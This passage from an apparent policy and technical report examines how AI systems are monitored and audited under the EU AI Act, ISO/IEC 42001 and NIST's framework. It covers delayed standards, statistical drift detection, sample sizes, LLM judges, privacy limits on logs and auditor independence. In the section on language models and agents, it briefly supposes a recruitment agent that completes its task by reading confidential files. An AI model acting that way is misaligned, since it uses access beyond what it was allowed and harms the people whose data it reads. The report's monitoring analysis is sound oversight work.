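EN 18286 mainly gives providers a structure for the procedures Article 17 requires, so CEN-CENELEC overstates its effect when it writes in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that "This standard changes everything".

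Even the legal effect is a little uncertain, because the European Commission's June 2025 request for standards described the presumption as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. The Commission would have had little reason to list EN 18286 if it expected no benefit for providers under Article 17, and an authority would find it awkward to penalise a company for following a standard the Commission had approved. Still, a cautious provider would keep its own evidence that it meets Article 17.

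Companies whose products are not high-risk can also use EN 18286, but they get less from it. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of the clauses for such a company, and another 37% after some reinterpretation. The remaining 16% would have almost no content because they concern duties the company doesn't have. If the maker of a spam filter advertised conformity with the standard, customers would learn about the company's working methods but very little about whether it complies with the law.

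### The standards that are still missing

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas. EN 18286 covers quality management, and standards for the other nine were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service. The main drafts below are those listed in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body.

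| Subject | Draft standard | Why it matters for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | How to treat risks that appear after release |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Which events a system must record |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | What deployers learn about a system's limits |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | How to test whether oversight works |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | How to verify protection against attacks |
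| Bias | prEN 18283 | How to measure differences between groups |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Whether the data suit the people a system is used on |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | How assessors should check a system |

BSI divides prEN 18229 differently. It puts logging, transparency and human oversight in one part, and accuracy and robustness in another.

The logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), may prove the most useful of these for monitoring. Its contents page has separate headings for events that providers need for post-market monitoring, events that help deployers watch a system, and events that may point to a substantial modification. However, its headings on remote biometric identification closely follow the minimum list in Article 12, and none includes the number of faces searched. Unless that number appears elsewhere in the text, the railway station's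 logs could meet the standard without containing enough information to calculate the error rate.

The missing standards are unlikely to set maximum error rates either. The JRC accepts that they may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every system, so it wants them to set rules for choosing metrics and thresholds and for showing that the choice suits the system. Such rules would still be progress, because a regulator could ask a provider to justify a questionnaire sent once a year.

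The work is late. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. According to the European Parliament's research service, a new request in June 2025 moved the deadline to August 2025, and they missed that too. A Council of the European Union timeline gives the second deadline as August 2026. EN 18286 would have met the August 2026 deadline, but the other standards would not.

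Part of the cause is that national delegations have to agree on the text of each standard. The JRC reported in 2024 that they were struggling to agree even on which standards to write and what each should cover. Much of the subject was also new, since existing product-safety standards contain little about fundamental rights.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21 to skip the final vote on a draft if the public consultation (the enquiry) went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version, which the committee would start preparing immediately after publication. Companies would get a standard sooner, but they might build their procedures around a text that the committee already planned to revise. EN 18286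 seems not to have skipped the vote, because iTeh Standards records that a formal vote on it closed in June 2026.

The Commission listed EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If the other standards take as long, CEN and CENELEC must adopt them by the end of August 2027 for the Commission to list them before the Annex III rules apply. Even then, providers would have almost no time to use them. The delay matters most to makers of face recognition systems, who need standards for the system itself, not just EN 18286, before they can avoid an outside assessment.

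As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, so the supplier of the CV-screening tool's language model has only the Code of Practice to follow.

### Who writes the standards?

The experts in JTC 21 decide much of what the Act's general words will mean in practice, and the public cannot easily find out who they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this in July 2025, arguing that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the committee's minutes and its working documents to be published, and it wanted consultants to name their clients.

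In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission distinguished supervising the work from writing the standards. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The standards organisations are responsible for the technical content, but the Commission can refuse to list a standard, and Parliament or a member state can object to one after it is listed. When the campaign group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it had no documents containing them.

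This did not settle the matter for the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who asked in May 2026 to meet Commission staff to discuss whether they had legal means to require more openness from the standards organisations. The decision of 25 November found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society, but encouraged it to press for more transparent procedures. This request was the headline of the Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

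The suggestions are not binding, but they are reasonable. Publishing affiliations should take little effort and would not slow the drafting. Publishing minutes is harder to judge, because experts may be less willing to compromise if their employers and competitors can read what they said. Lawmakers will have a chance to decide, because the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

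### One monitoring programme for three frameworks

A company that wants to satisfy all three frameworks can collect most of the data it needs just once. The simplest approach is to collect it to the AI Act's standard, which is usually the strictest, and to label every record with the system and version it concerns.

The labels matter because an ISO/IEC 42001 audit covers the organisation, while a regulator will ask about one product. Suppose a company sells three hiring tools and plans a monthly bias check for each, or 36 checks a year. It completes 33 of them, or 92%. If all three missed checks belong to the same tool, nobody checked that tool for a quarter of the year. This gap would be visible in labelled records but not in the company-wide figure.

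An auditor who checks only whether staff followed the company's procedures has met ISO/IEC 42001's requirements for internal audits. If the audit plan also covers the points in Article 17 of the AI Act, the same audit can help the company show that it complies with the Act. The audit counts towards MEASURE 1.3 in NIST's framework only if someone who did not develop the tool also helps to assess its risks or the measures used to track them.

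The table applies this to the maker of the CV-screening tool. It is an interpretation, because no authority has published a list of shared evidence for the three frameworks.

| Evidence | AI Act | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | Can one record serve all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event logs | Required for each system and kept for at least six months | Expected, unless the company justifies leaving out the control | Useful for monitoring in production | Yes, if the logs meet the Act's rules |
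| Performance metrics | Compared with the legal requirements | Compared with the company's objectives | Compared with the company's risk tolerance | Yes, but with three separate evaluations |
| Incident records | Basis for reports to authorities | Basis for corrections and for informing users | Basis for informing everyone affected | Yes, but each notice is separate |
| Internal audits | Helpful if they cover Article 17 | Required | Helpful if they assess the tool's risks | Partly |
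| Post-market monitoring plan | Required for each system | Can support the company's plan for operating the tool | Can serve as the monitoring plan under MANAGE 4.1 | Yes, if written for the Act |
| Serious incident report | Required within 2, 10 or 15 days | Not required | Not required | No, AI Act only |
| Technical documentation and declaration of conformity | Required | No equivalent declaration | No equivalent declaration | No, though some test results can be reused |
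| Statement of applicability | Not required | Required | Not required | No, ISO/IEC 42001 only |
| List of risks the company cannot measure | Not required as a separate list | Not required as a separate list | Recommended under MEASURE 1.1 | No, though it can inform the other two |

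## How well can monitoring detect that a system has got worse?

Monitoring can reveal a large, sudden decline within days if the correct answers become known quickly. It is much less reliable when the decline is small, affects a minority of users, or concerns decisions whose results nobody sees. None of the three frameworks sets a minimum sample size or a limit on false alarms, so a company's records can be complete even if its checks are too weak to detect a serious fault.

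### Changes in inputs and changes in correct answers

A system can lose accuracy because its inputs change or because the correct answers to the same inputs change. Statisticians write the distribution of inputs as P(x) and the probability that y is the correct answer for input x as P(y|x). Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, call a change in P(x) alone "covariate shift" and a change in P(y|x) alone "concept drift". The darker winter footage at the railway station was covariate shift.

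Many monitoring tools look only at inputs because these are available immediately. Suppose 40% of applicants for warehouse jobs have a forklift licence, and the CV-screening tool shortlists exactly those applicants. At release, 80% of licence holders and 20% of the other applicants are suitable for the job, so the tool is wrong about one applicant in five. The table shows two later changes.

| | Applicants with a licence | Suitable, with a licence | Suitable, without one | Tool's error rate |
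|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 40% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| A free training course opens nearby | 65% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Robots replace most of the forklifts | 40% | 50% | 40% | 44% |

A test on inputs would raise an alarm after the training course, even though the tool is as accurate as before, and would miss the more than doubled error rate after the robots arrive. Dolin and colleagues point out that tests for covariate shift assume P(y|x) is unchanged, which organisations usually cannot verify.

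Real hospital data show a similar mismatch. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 reached a Canadian hospital group. A detector that compared both the images and the model's outputs picked up the first wave, with a delay. But the model's AUROC hardly moved. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.)

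That stable figure was an average over 14 conditions, which can hide changes in single conditions. When the researchers simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for single conditions were more sensitive. The detectors also needed a lot of data. With 4,000 images, which a small clinic might need months to take, the share of men had to rise by 40% before the result was statistically significant. With 500 images, no increase the researchers tried was enough.

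Some input changes do cause harm. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, simulated the deployment of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using the records of 143,049 Toronto patients. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests. The researchers detected both changes without knowing which patients had died, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease had fallen by 0.12. An upgrade to a third blood test produced no detectable shift.

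An input alarm is therefore best used as a reason to check accuracy, as Kore and colleagues recommend, rather than as proof of a fault. The right repair also depends on the type of shift. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites research in which people mistook one type of shift for another and recalibrated the model, which made its probabilities less reliable.

### A drift index and its misleading thresholds

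The most common measure of input drift in industry is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts inputs into categories and compares their shares:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs in category i at release and qᵢ is the share now. If nothing has changed, every term is zero. For the training course, the share of licence holders rose from 0.40 to 0.65 and the share of other applicants fell from 0.60 to 0.35:

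PSI = (0.40 − 0.65) ln(0.40 / 0.65) + (0.60 − 0.35) ln(0.60 / 0.35) = 0.121 + 0.135 = 0.256

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.10 means little change, and 0.25 or more means a significant change that calls for action. The PSI for the training course would therefore be high enough to call for action, while the PSI for the robots would be zero.

According to *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026), these thresholds for the population stability index (PSI) have no statistical basis. Their false alarm rate depends on the number of categories and the sample sizes. If the data distribution has not changed, PSI × nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, where n and m are the two sample sizes and r is the number of categories.

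Suppose an employer with 125 applicants a month sorts them into ten categories and compares each month with the one before. Even if nothing changes, the population stability index (PSI) will average about 0.14. By chance, it will reach 0.10 or more in about seven months out of ten and 0.25 or more in about one month out of 13. For all 200 employers combined, with 25,000 applicants a month, a PSI of 0.0014 would be statistically significant, although a change that small rarely matters.

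Calibration removes most false alarms in small samples if the company uses the right formula. In Ba's simulations with five categories and two samples of equal size, multiplying the population stability index (PSI) by only the size of the new sample raised the false alarm rate from 5% to about 32%. That formula is correct only when the reference shares are known exactly. Calibration does not show whether a real change is harmful. To determine that, Dolin and colleagues propose testing performance directly and raising an alarm only if it has fallen by more than a margin the organisation chose in advance.

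### How many labelled cases does a check need?

A direct test of performance needs labelled cases, meaning cases with known correct answers. Suppose a system had a 5% error rate at release and its provider wants to know if the rate has reached 8%. The provider accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if the rate really is 8%. With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.08, the usual approximation gives

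n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]² ≈ 383

The provider would expect about 19 errors among 383 cases at the old rate and 31 at the new one, and would raise an alarm at 27. This calculation assumes that the provider knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate the old rate from a sample too, it needs two samples of about 834 cases each.

Monitoring performance for smaller groups takes far more work. For a group that makes up 5% of users, a random sample must contain about 7,660 cases to include 383 from that group. At five minutes per case, labelling them would take one person about four months of full-time work. The provider could label only cases from that group, but it would need to know who belongs to it. Data protection law limits what the provider can know about users' ethnicity or health.

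Monitoring only the overall error rate is risky because it can miss a large increase in errors for a small group of users. If the error rate rises from 5% to 25% for 5% of users and stays at 5% for everyone else, the overall rate rises only to 6%, which is easy to mistake for chance.

Rare events create a similar problem. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) discusses a standard formula for tests that allow no failures: n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability). To show with 95% confidence that the railway station's system recognises at least 99% of wanted people, the police would need 299 known appearances by wanted people without a miss. If two wanted people pass through the station each day, this would take five months even if officers identified every one of them, and winter may be over by then.

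### False alarms and slow declines

A company that monitors many metrics will get alarms even if nothing is wrong. Testing 40 metrics weekly at the 1% level produces about 21 false alarms a year (40 × 52 × 0.01). If the metrics are independent, about one week in three will have at least one false alarm. Staff who have investigated 20 false alarms may not look closely at the next alarm.

Dividing the 1% level by 40 makes the test stricter and cuts false alarms to about one every two years. But detecting the rise from 5% to 8% then takes about 1,080 labelled cases for each metric, up from about 600. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a compromise that limits the share of alarms that are false instead of trying to prevent nearly all false alarms. Ba compared the options in a simulation with 20 input features, five of which had drifted.

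| Method | Share of alarms that were false | Share of drifted features detected |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26% | almost 100% |
| Level divided by the number of features | 0.1% | 61% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 5% | 91% |

Repeatedly testing the same figure also increases false alarms. In experiments reported in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023), uncorrected repeated tests produced false alarms far more often than their stated 5% rate, while cumulative sum (CUSUM) methods stayed close to that rate when accuracy was stable.

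CUSUM adds up small deviations over time, so it is good at detecting slow declines. In the monitoring plan for the CV-screening tool, staff check 400 CVs a month, expect 8 with wrongly extracted information and act at 16. If the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the average month has 12 errors, and the monthly check will usually miss the change. A CUSUM chart instead keeps a running score:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 10)

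Here xₜ is the number of errors in month t, and 10 is halfway between the old average and the new one. Months with fewer than 10 errors lower the score, but never below zero. If the alarm threshold is 8 and every month has 12 errors, the score goes 2, 4, 6, 8 and triggers the alarm in the fourth month.

Detection times vary with the actual counts. On average, the monthly rule takes about six and a half months to detect the rise to 3%, and the CUSUM chart takes about four and a half. Both give a false alarm roughly once in 11 or 12 years. The chart's faster detection is useful, but the tool would still process more than 100,000 applications before the chart detected the rise.

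Lowering the threshold speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical risk models, inserted a shift into each of 48 simulated data streams. With a low threshold, CUSUM caught 41 of the shifts and raised 59 false alarms. With a threshold twice as high, it caught 38 and raised 11. Missing three more shifts seems acceptable in exchange for 48 fewer false alarms, unless each missed shift could injure someone.

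Monitoring can detect obvious faults quickly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) simulated a hospital that sends 100 chest X-rays a day to an AI system. When the share of unsuitable images rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%, their method detected the change within two days. But these were images of the wrong kind, which are easier to recognise than a gradual change in ordinary X-rays.

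### Correct answers that arrive late or never

These calculations assume that someone can find out the correct answer. An employer that hires three people a month would need more than ten years to collect 383 appraisals. Pooling data from 200 such employers would cover 600 new hires a month, but their appraisals might not be available for another year.

Rejected applicants never get an appraisal. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lenders have the same problem, because only people who got a loan can repay it. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that a company can still compare selection rates between groups, because this requires only the system's decisions and people's demographic data.

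Evaluators can sometimes use the outcomes of people who were selected to estimate the outcomes of those who were not. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied applications for professional jobs at a large US company that knew the outcomes only of people it had interviewed. One of its methods gives more weight to interviewed people who resemble those the company turned away. If recruiters interviewed one in ten applicants with an employment gap, each one interviewed counts ten times. By this estimate, the company would have hired 32% of the applicants a conventional algorithm chose for interview, compared with 10% of those the recruiters chose.

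The method fails if recruiters chose whom to interview using information that is missing from the data. Li and colleagues considered this unlikely, because the recruiters saw little beyond the CVs. The researchers also compared applicants whom the company had randomly assigned to strict and lenient recruiters. People whom strict recruiters selected did no better than the others, so the recruiters were probably not spotting talent that the data missed. However, the researchers measured whether the company hired someone, and had job performance ratings for only a small subset.

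Weighting also fails if some people have no chance of selection. If a tool rejects everyone with an employment gap, there are no interview results from that group to weight. The simplest solution is to interview a few rejected applicants, chosen at random. For the CV-screening tool, interviewing 1% of them would add one interview a month for each employer. This takes recruiters some time, but it produces evidence that statistical adjustment can't replace. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* similarly suggests that radiologists could read a random selection of the X-rays that AI clears without them.

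A system can also change the outcomes that people use to judge it. Suppose a hospital's AI warns that a patient will develop sepsis, a doctor gives antibiotics and the patient stays well. The correct warning then looks false in the records. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) shows that a CUSUM chart may raise too many or too few alarms if it does not correct for this effect. The correction requires a model of how staff decide on treatment, and the hospital may need a separate study to build one.

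### Getting more from few labels, or from none

If labels are expensive, a company can choose which cases to label. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) proposes dividing cases into groups, sampling more heavily where errors seem likely, and weighting the results so that the overall estimate stays unbiased.

Suppose the CV-screening tool is unsure about 10% of its decisions and wrong in 32% of those, but wrong in only 2% of the rest, so its overall error rate is 5%. If staff take about 27% of their sample from the unsure decisions, 240 labels give the same precision as 383 random ones. If the tool's confidence is a poor guide to its errors, this method saves fewer labels and can even require more than random sampling. This can happen after drift, when the company most needs a precise answer.

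Other methods use no labels. The simplest estimates accuracy from the system's stated confidence. If the system reports 80% confidence in each decision, it should be right about 80% of the time. This works only as long as the stated confidence matches the actual accuracy. After the robots arrive in the warehouse, the tool's confidence is still 80%, but its accuracy is 56%.

A more sophisticated method looks for inputs on which several plausible versions of a model disagree. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses this disagreement to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. The method's guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rate varied noticeably between runs. Disagreement is most informative when inputs are unfamiliar, and it is unreliable when the correct answers have changed but the inputs look the same.

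*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates how a model will perform in a new place by correcting for both selective labels and covariate shift. On intensive-care records, its estimate was closer to the truth than those from methods that corrected for only one. The method depends on four assumptions, two of which cannot be tested directly with the available data: that, among people with the same recorded features, selection into the labelled data was unrelated to the outcome, and that people with the same features have the same probability of each outcome in both places.

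Most label-free methods can estimate the effect of new inputs only if the relationship between inputs and correct outputs has stayed the same. Detecting a change in that relationship requires new labels. The research literature has paid little attention to monitoring without labels. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and industry publications, it made up 2.5% of the recorded monitoring goals, compared with 18.8% for detecting a loss of performance.

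### Two systems in working hospitals

Much of this evidence comes from simulations or old records, but *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* followed a live system for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays at 12 US hospitals. The system went into use in November 2020, and the researchers evaluated 683 images in the first week and 5,335 between January and March 2021. The share of patients with COVID-19 fell from 20.4% to 4.8% between the two periods.

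*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review, reports on what appears to be the same system. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. The second sample included only 258 patients with COVID-19. If they were spread evenly over four periods, each estimate would have a standard error of nearly 0.04, so chance could easily produce this range without any drift. Even with 12 hospitals and correct answers from a routine laboratory test, there were too few positive cases to distinguish a moderate decline from noise.

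In the other case, people could see that something had changed without knowing the correct answers. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes how the mix of patients and symptoms shifted so much early in the pandemic that a sepsis model produced 43% more alerts, and its users temporarily switched it off. Counting outputs is easy and immediate, and it was enough to detect this change, but it would not reveal a model that gave the usual number of alerts about the wrong patients.

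### Language models and agents

These methods need errors that can be counted, which is often difficult with language models. A chatbot can answer a question about parental leave correctly in many different ways, and an accurate answer can still be incomplete or rude. The company must first write down what counts as an error, and even then two careful reviewers may disagree.

Outputs also vary between runs of the same version. In the monitoring plan for the CV-screening tool, the provider holds back an update if more than 40 of the 2,000 test results change. If 30 results differ when staff run the old model twice, 45 changes after an update are weak evidence against the new version. The provider has to measure this normal variation first, by running the same test several times on the same version.

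AI agents take longer to check because they carry out tasks in many steps. Suppose a recruitment agent takes 60 steps to fill a vacancy, each with a 1% chance of a mistake that spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, about 45% of its tasks will fail. A reviewer who samples individual steps might underestimate this failure rate, because about 99% of the steps would be correct. A reviewer who wants to explain a failure may have to read all 60. Checking only the final result is quicker, but it would miss an agent that filled the vacancy by reading confidential files.

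Automated checks can help within a single answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM to text as a language model produces it, to detect when the model starts to make things up. One version of the detector had an average delay of about 12 tokens (words or parts of words), so it could in principle stop an answer within a sentence or so after that starts.

Suppliers can also change a product without their customers noticing. A customer can detect such an update only by recording version numbers and repeating its own tests. Even suppliers can struggle to confirm that their product has got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that intermittently made its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. Users complained early in August, but the company found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation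 in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. In *Anthropic*, the developer Willison quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes, all of which the company had resolved by 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so users reported very different symptoms. The underlying model had not changed, so a customer that tested only the model would have found nothing wrong. Tests therefore need to cover the whole product, including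 its settings and instructions.

### AI models as judges

People cannot read millions of answers, so companies increasingly use a second AI model to grade the first. This judge model is fast and cheap, and can apply the same written criteria to every answer. But its mistakes distort the results, and can do so even when it has a high rate of agreement with people.

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and an automated judge flags 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. The judge agrees with human reviewers on almost 95% of answers, about the same as a judge that approved every answer. It flags 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25% of answers, nearly twice the true error rate, and more than half of those flags are mistaken.

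If the company knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the figure:

true error rate = (share flagged − false flag rate) / (detection rate − false flag rate)

In this example, the true rate is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05. To find how often the judge flags faulty answers (0.90) and how often it wrongly flags good ones (0.05), people must grade a random sample of both flagged and approved answers. The judge's mistakes also add noise, so detecting a rise in the true rate from 5% to 8% takes about 860 answers instead of 383. The larger sample hardly matters when grading an answer costs almost nothing.

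The greater danger is that the judge changes. If the chatbot's error rate rises to 8%, the share of flagged answers goes up from 9.25% to 11.8%. If the chatbot stays the same but an update makes the judge flag 8% of correct answers instead of 5%, the share rises to 12.1%. The two cases look almost identical on a dashboard. A company should therefore keep the judge's version fixed and have people recheck the judge whenever it or the chatbot changes. A judge that was good at finding the chatbot's old mistakes may miss new ones. If both run on the same underlying model, the judge may also share the chatbot's factual errors and so fail to flag them.

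### Privacy limits on logs

The best evidence about a language model is often in its users' conversations, which may contain private information such as health details or business secrets. Anthropic's privacy controls restrict when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. According to the explanation Willison quotes, these controls protected users but kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

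Removing names from logs does not always make users anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities could allow outsiders to identify its user. For example, if an entry shows that somebody in a small office asked about cancer treatment at 9.14 on Monday, a colleague may be able to work out who it was.

One alternative is to analyse conversations automatically and show staff only general patterns. Anthropic's Clio tool works this way, and Anthropic describes a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". Suppose a similar tool reports only topics with at least 500 conversations a month. If an employer's chatbot gives 40 people a month wrong answers about adoption leave, their questions will be grouped under the larger topic of parental leave, and staff will not see the problem. Lowering the minimum to 20 would reveal it, but could also expose what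 a small group of employees had asked. Clio also cannot establish what a user intended, so a pattern that looks like misuse may be innocent.

A company can get around part of this problem by running a judge model inside the employer's own systems and exporting only the number of errors for each topic, or by asking some users for permission to review their conversations. The counts would not show why an answer was wrong, though, and users who agree to a review may ask less sensitive questions than those who refuse. Fictional test questions avoid both problems, and staff can read every answer, but the questions cover only topics that somebody thought to include.

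## Can outside verifiers be independent, competent and numerous enough?

Outside verifiers can already answer narrow questions well, such as whether a hiring tool shortlists fewer women than men. But there are too few to examine every important AI system in depth, and the company they examine usually chooses and pays them. Both problems have remedies, though companies would have to give up some control over who checks them and what the public learns.

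### A shortage of assessors

A country must appoint an authority to vet its notified bodies before they can assess AI systems. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are late in doing this, and such delays were among the reasons the European Union gave for postponing the high-risk rules. The list of designated bodies changes as countries catch up. The Commission's public database, NANDO, shows each body, its country and what it may assess.

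Countries have also organised enforcement differently. Cyprus made one commissioner responsible for vetting notified bodies, supervising the market and answering enquiries, while Finland divided the work among several authorities. A single office suits a country with few AI experts. Finland's approach makes better use of regulators who already know their sectors, but each needs some AI expertise.

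Medical devices show how a shortage of outside verifiers can develop. Stricter EU device rules began to apply in May 2021. By October 2022, according to the Commission's survey of notified bodies, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules and the bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Even at 200 certificates a month, the remaining 6,130 would have taken more than two and a half years. In 2023, lawmakers extended the deadline for many older devices to meet the new rules from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028.

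The AI Act should create a shorter queue, because most Annex III providers assess themselves and the regulated products already needed an outside assessment. But makers of AI medical devices will take their questions about the Act to the same assessors who review their devices. The high-risk rules for products begin in August 2028, less than five months before the later of the two extended device deadlines. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports that Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, warned that a shortage of reviewers could "massively hinder" AI regulation. Team-NB's members would benefit from faster designation, but their experience with devices makes the warning credible.

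Regulators of general-purpose models are short of people too. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office's safety unit had about 40 by October, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

By a rough calculation, 36 people can test only a few models at a time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists five new models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Suppose five officials spent 20 working days on each model, the minimum time that the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate for most outside evaluations. That would take 500 days of staff time, about 70% of what 36 people can do in four weeks. The AI Office doesn't have to test every model itself, since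 it can read developers' reports and investigate the doubtful ones, but this relies on somebody else having tested the models properly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments.

### When the company picks and pays its auditor

An auditor under commercial pressure can usually favour its client without falsifying anything, by agreeing to a narrower scope or describing a serious fault as a minor one. A company can also ask several firms how they would do the audit and hire the most lenient. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certification bodies from advising the clients they certify, but those clients still pay the fees.

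An auditor faces more pressure from a client that provides a larger share of its income. If all clients pay the same amount, a certification body with 300 clients loses 0.3% of its revenue when one leaves, while an evaluator with three loses a third. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so an evaluator that charges for its work may depend heavily on each of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) states that developers can also substantially influence the timing and scope of assessments that use non-public information, and whether the results are published.

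Some of the best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

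Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

The researchers introduced most of these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI, because an auditor compares one chimney reading with one legal limit. The findings apply best to similarly measurable questions, such as how often a face recognition system is wrong on a fixed set of winter footage. They apply less well to whether a provider's risk management is "appropriate", since two honest auditors could disagree.

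The table applies the main remedies to AI audits.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Companies shopping for a lenient auditor | The assigned auditor may not know the technology |
| Payment from a common pool | Auditors fearing the loss of a client | Somebody has to set the fee and collect the money |
| Repeat tests by a second auditor | Careless or false results going unnoticed | Extra cost |
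| Publication of findings | Companies burying bad results | Some details would help attackers |
| A waiting period between jobs at auditors and AI companies | Auditors going easy on a future employer | It keeps some scarce experts out of auditing |

Outside verification can still work despite these difficulties. For example, an authority could draw at random from a short list of auditors qualified for face recognition, and an auditor could publish its findings without describing how to get around a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions, disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop around. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

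Reputation can keep auditors honest if customers can find out which firms are lenient, because a certificate from a lenient firm is worth little. In Gujarat, nobody could tell which auditors were lenient until the researchers repeated the measurements. Repeating the tests for even a small random share of AI audits would therefore make reputation a stronger check on auditors.

Some developers are voluntarily giving outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has started to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. These safeguards matter, but Anthropic still chose the evaluator, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether its approach will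 create meaningful oversight. As Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outsiders, Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar doubts about the field's independence.

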